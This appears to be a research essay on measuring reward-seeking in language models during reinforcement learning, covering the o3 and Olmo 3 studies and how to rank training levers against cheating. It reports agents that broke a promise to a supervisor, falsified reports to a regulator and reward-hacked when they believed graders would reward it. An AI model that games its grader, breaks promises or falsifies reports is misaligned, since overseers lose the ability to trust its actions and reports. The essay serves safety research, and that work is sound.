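Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in o3, a language model that OpenAI had trained at scale. They tested four versions saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Counting remarks about graders would not have been enough to measure reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, an early and a late version reasoned openly about the grader at about the same rate, in 30 to 32% of transcripts. A system can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

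The researchers therefore changed the system's beliefs and measured how its behaviour changed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

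R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, the grader doesn't)

or the same difference in log-odds. They didn't simply state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable system may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, a system sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

The documents have to describe two authorities that want different things, because a system that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. This happened in early trials. A system trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

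To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right authority in every case, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader. The method itself might also be biased towards the grader, but a constant bias couldn't explain a rise in the measured preference for the grader during training.

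For o3, they trained 36 copies of each of the four versions, covering every pair of four authorities in three coding styles and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, while conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the shift toward the grader came simply from later versions remembering the documents better. The shift was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

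Højmark and colleagues tested an agent that had to promise its supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. They made the agent believe either that the grader rewarded finished tasks or that it rewarded honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
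| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the agent could falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

To use these results in a simplified model, a developer has to translate them into shares. Let p be the fraction of rollouts that follow the grader, q the fraction that follow the opposing authority, and h the fraction in which the system remembers the documents at all. The difference between the two rates is then roughly

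h(p − q)

Assuming h is 1 and q is 0, reward-seeking rose from 16% to 78% of rollouts. The true shares could be higher, because Højmark and colleagues found that systems rarely recalled the documents in some environments. The translation also assumes that each rollout follows one authority completely.

### What could explain both o3 and Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The study compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, while the o3 study followed a single run at four points, but both should have shown an increase if reinforcement learning always produced reward-seeking.

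A low starting share could explain the difference if the softmax rule is right. Under that rule, a rise from 16% to 78% takes about 7.1/D units of training, where D is the reward gap. With the same gap and amount of training, a system that started at 1% would reach only about 1.2%, and such an experiment would probably miss the change. This is the sort of reason Geodesic has emphasised a system's condition going into reinforcement learning. But under the replicator equation, the same training would take the second system from 1% to 16%, which should be noticeable. Whether a low starting share can explain the difference therefore again depends on k.

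Two other systems in the o3 study provide weak evidence about k. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with versions that had learned to cheat. The difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. If these differences were shares, the odds would have grown about 12-fold and 9-fold, which are fairly similar increases from very different starting points. If both models had the same reward gap and amount of training, the replicator equation would predict a rise to about 20% for Kimi K2.5, and the softmax rule a rise to less than 3%. The actual figure of 15% is closer to the replicator equation's prediction. But the models may have learned at different speeds, and an error of a few points in Kimi K2.5's starting figure would change the comparison a lot. This evidence is too weak to settle the value of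 k, but it makes a low starting share less convincing as a complete explanation of the Olmo result.

Differences in the amount of reinforcement learning, the number of environments or the reward gap could also explain the two results. For example, *Physics of RL* predicts that a system trained in fewer environments is less likely to become a reward-seeker. Because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways at once, any of these explanations can be made to fit both results, so the results don't show which parameter matters most. To find out, a modeller would need to measure the starting share and the reward gap separately for each system, then check whether one set of equations predicted an increase in o3 and almost none in Olmo 3.

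There is also evidence that reinforcement learning affected Olmo in a related way. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports how often the models say they are being tested. Such remarks were almost absent during the initial training on text, became much more common when the models learned from example answers, nearly disappeared when they learned from preferences between answers, and increased again during reinforcement learning. About three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, the only difference between two versions of the model, roughly doubled the rate.

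This doesn't contradict the finding on Olmo 3, because a system can notice a test without trying to please a grader. But it shows that the stages just before reinforcement learning can change a starting share considerably. The two versions with different amounts of reinforcement learning would also be useful for a further experiment with the invented documents. The versions are otherwise the same, so any difference between them would be due to the extra training.

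Olmo models can probably learn this kind of behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which Olmo-7b learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and some versions then misbehaved on other tests. Versions that relied on prompts gave the most extreme examples of misbehaviour, while some that relied on synthetic documents misbehaved more often overall. The details of the set-up therefore matter even within one family of models.

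The measurement could also have missed reward-seeking in Olmo 3. If the system recalled the documents in only a tenth of its rollouts, a reward-seeking share of 50% would produce a difference of just 5 percentage points. A null result is therefore most convincing if the same method can detect reward-seeking in a version of the same model trained to show it.

### Testing the order itself

None of these experiments directly tests a ranking of levers. Hu and colleagues came fairly close in their work on cheating that spreads between agents. They calculated how many honest programs would stop the spread and then tried several numbers of them, but this tested only one lever. To test a ranking, a researcher has to apply several levers to the same system and compare the measured order of their effects with the order the simplified model predicted.

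Suppose she tries five levers that cost the same, and cheating reaches 25% without any of them. These figures are invented:

| Lever | Predicted final share | Measured final share |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the tests | 2% | 8% |
| Clean the initial data | 4% | 6% |
| Stop training earlier | 5% | 12% |
| Teach more honest programming first | 9% | 21% |
| Use larger batches | 10% | 17% |

Every forecast is too low, one of them by a factor of four, but the order is nearly right. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement as

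ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of levers and d is the difference between a lever's predicted and measured ranks. It is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for a reversed order and about zero on average for random guesses. In this example, two pairs of neighbours have changed places, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. That sounds impressive, but a random order of five levers would do at least as well about one time in 15.

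The correlation also counts a mistake at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. A developer who can use only one lever cares mainly about how much she loses by following the model. Here she would repair the tests and end up with 8% cheating, when the best lever would have left 6%. A model with a lower correlation could be more useful to her if it always identified the best lever.

Identical runs can also end differently by chance. If the final share typically varies by 3 percentage points from run to run, she needs about 18 runs per lever for a true difference of 2 points to be twice its standard error. Testing five levers, plus 18 more runs with no lever, takes 108 runs. She could do this with small language models, but not with the largest ones.

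She should also test combinations. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) does this for a different question: which abilities account for the gains when reinforcement learning improves a system that answers questions by searching for information. Selvendran divides the work into reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. He assigns each part to the system from either before or after reinforcement learning, and tests all 16 combinations.

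Selvendran then divides the total gain using Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The same calculation works for levers. In the earlier example of a coding model with two ways to cheat, the first block achieves nothing and the second achieves the whole benefit, regardless of which way the developer blocks first. Each block therefore has a Shapley value of half the total benefit. Separate interaction terms show that the benefit comes only from blocking both.

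In Selvendran's experiments, writing search queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain, but the ranking of the other components depended on the system. Extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, while smaller base models relied on the combination of reasoning and deciding when to search. These components are not safety measures, but the result suggests that a ranking of levers found on a small model may not hold for a large one. It would be better to repeat the test at several sizes and see whether the ranking changes.

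Testing training levers costs more than Selvendran's method, which doesn't retrain anything. Testing every combination of four levers would take 16 sets of training runs. A researcher with less money could test each lever alone, all four together, and the pairs she has particular reason to suspect.

Existing work on remedies doesn't yet provide such a test. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and others, in which training on open cheating made systems misbehave in other situations. They add that inoculation prompting, which presents the cheating as permitted, can partly prevent this. This doesn't establish whether inoculation is better than spending the same money on repairing the tests. Comparing several remedies in one set-up would answer that question, and would also test a simplified model if someone wrote down the model's predicted order before the results came in.

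### Levers that act on motives

The developer's measured ranking may also depend on whether she measures actions or motives. Puria argues that researchers should be humble about predicting the effects of training changes that target motives, such as inoculation prompting. A developer who counted cheating only in familiar environments could rank inoculation prompting just as high if it had only confined reward-seeking to certain environments as if it had replaced it.

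This is a problem for the model as well as the measurement. If nobody knows whether inoculation will raise or lower the share of reward-seeking, the modeller can't represent it as a reduction in one parameter. She could run the model both ways, but inoculation might rank first in one case and last in the other. For now, she might leave such levers out of the predicted ranking and test them separately.

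A lever's effect may also change as training continues. The usual response to misbehaviour is to train against it, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker may learn only that graders punish that behaviour in those situations. They cite earlier research in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when the system was more aware of its graders. A lever that works well on an early version of o3 could therefore rank much lower on a late one, when the system depends more on its beliefs about the grader. A researcher could test this by applying the same levers to both versions and comparing the rankings.

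She could include motives in that experiment by reusing the invented documents. After applying each lever, she would train two copies of the resulting system on opposite beliefs about the grader and compare their behaviour. With one coding style and one opposing authority, she would need only 12 extra copies for each version of o3, two for each of the five levers and two for an untreated system. If a lever reduced cheating but not the difference between the two copies, the system might still cheat whenever it believed the grader would reward it.
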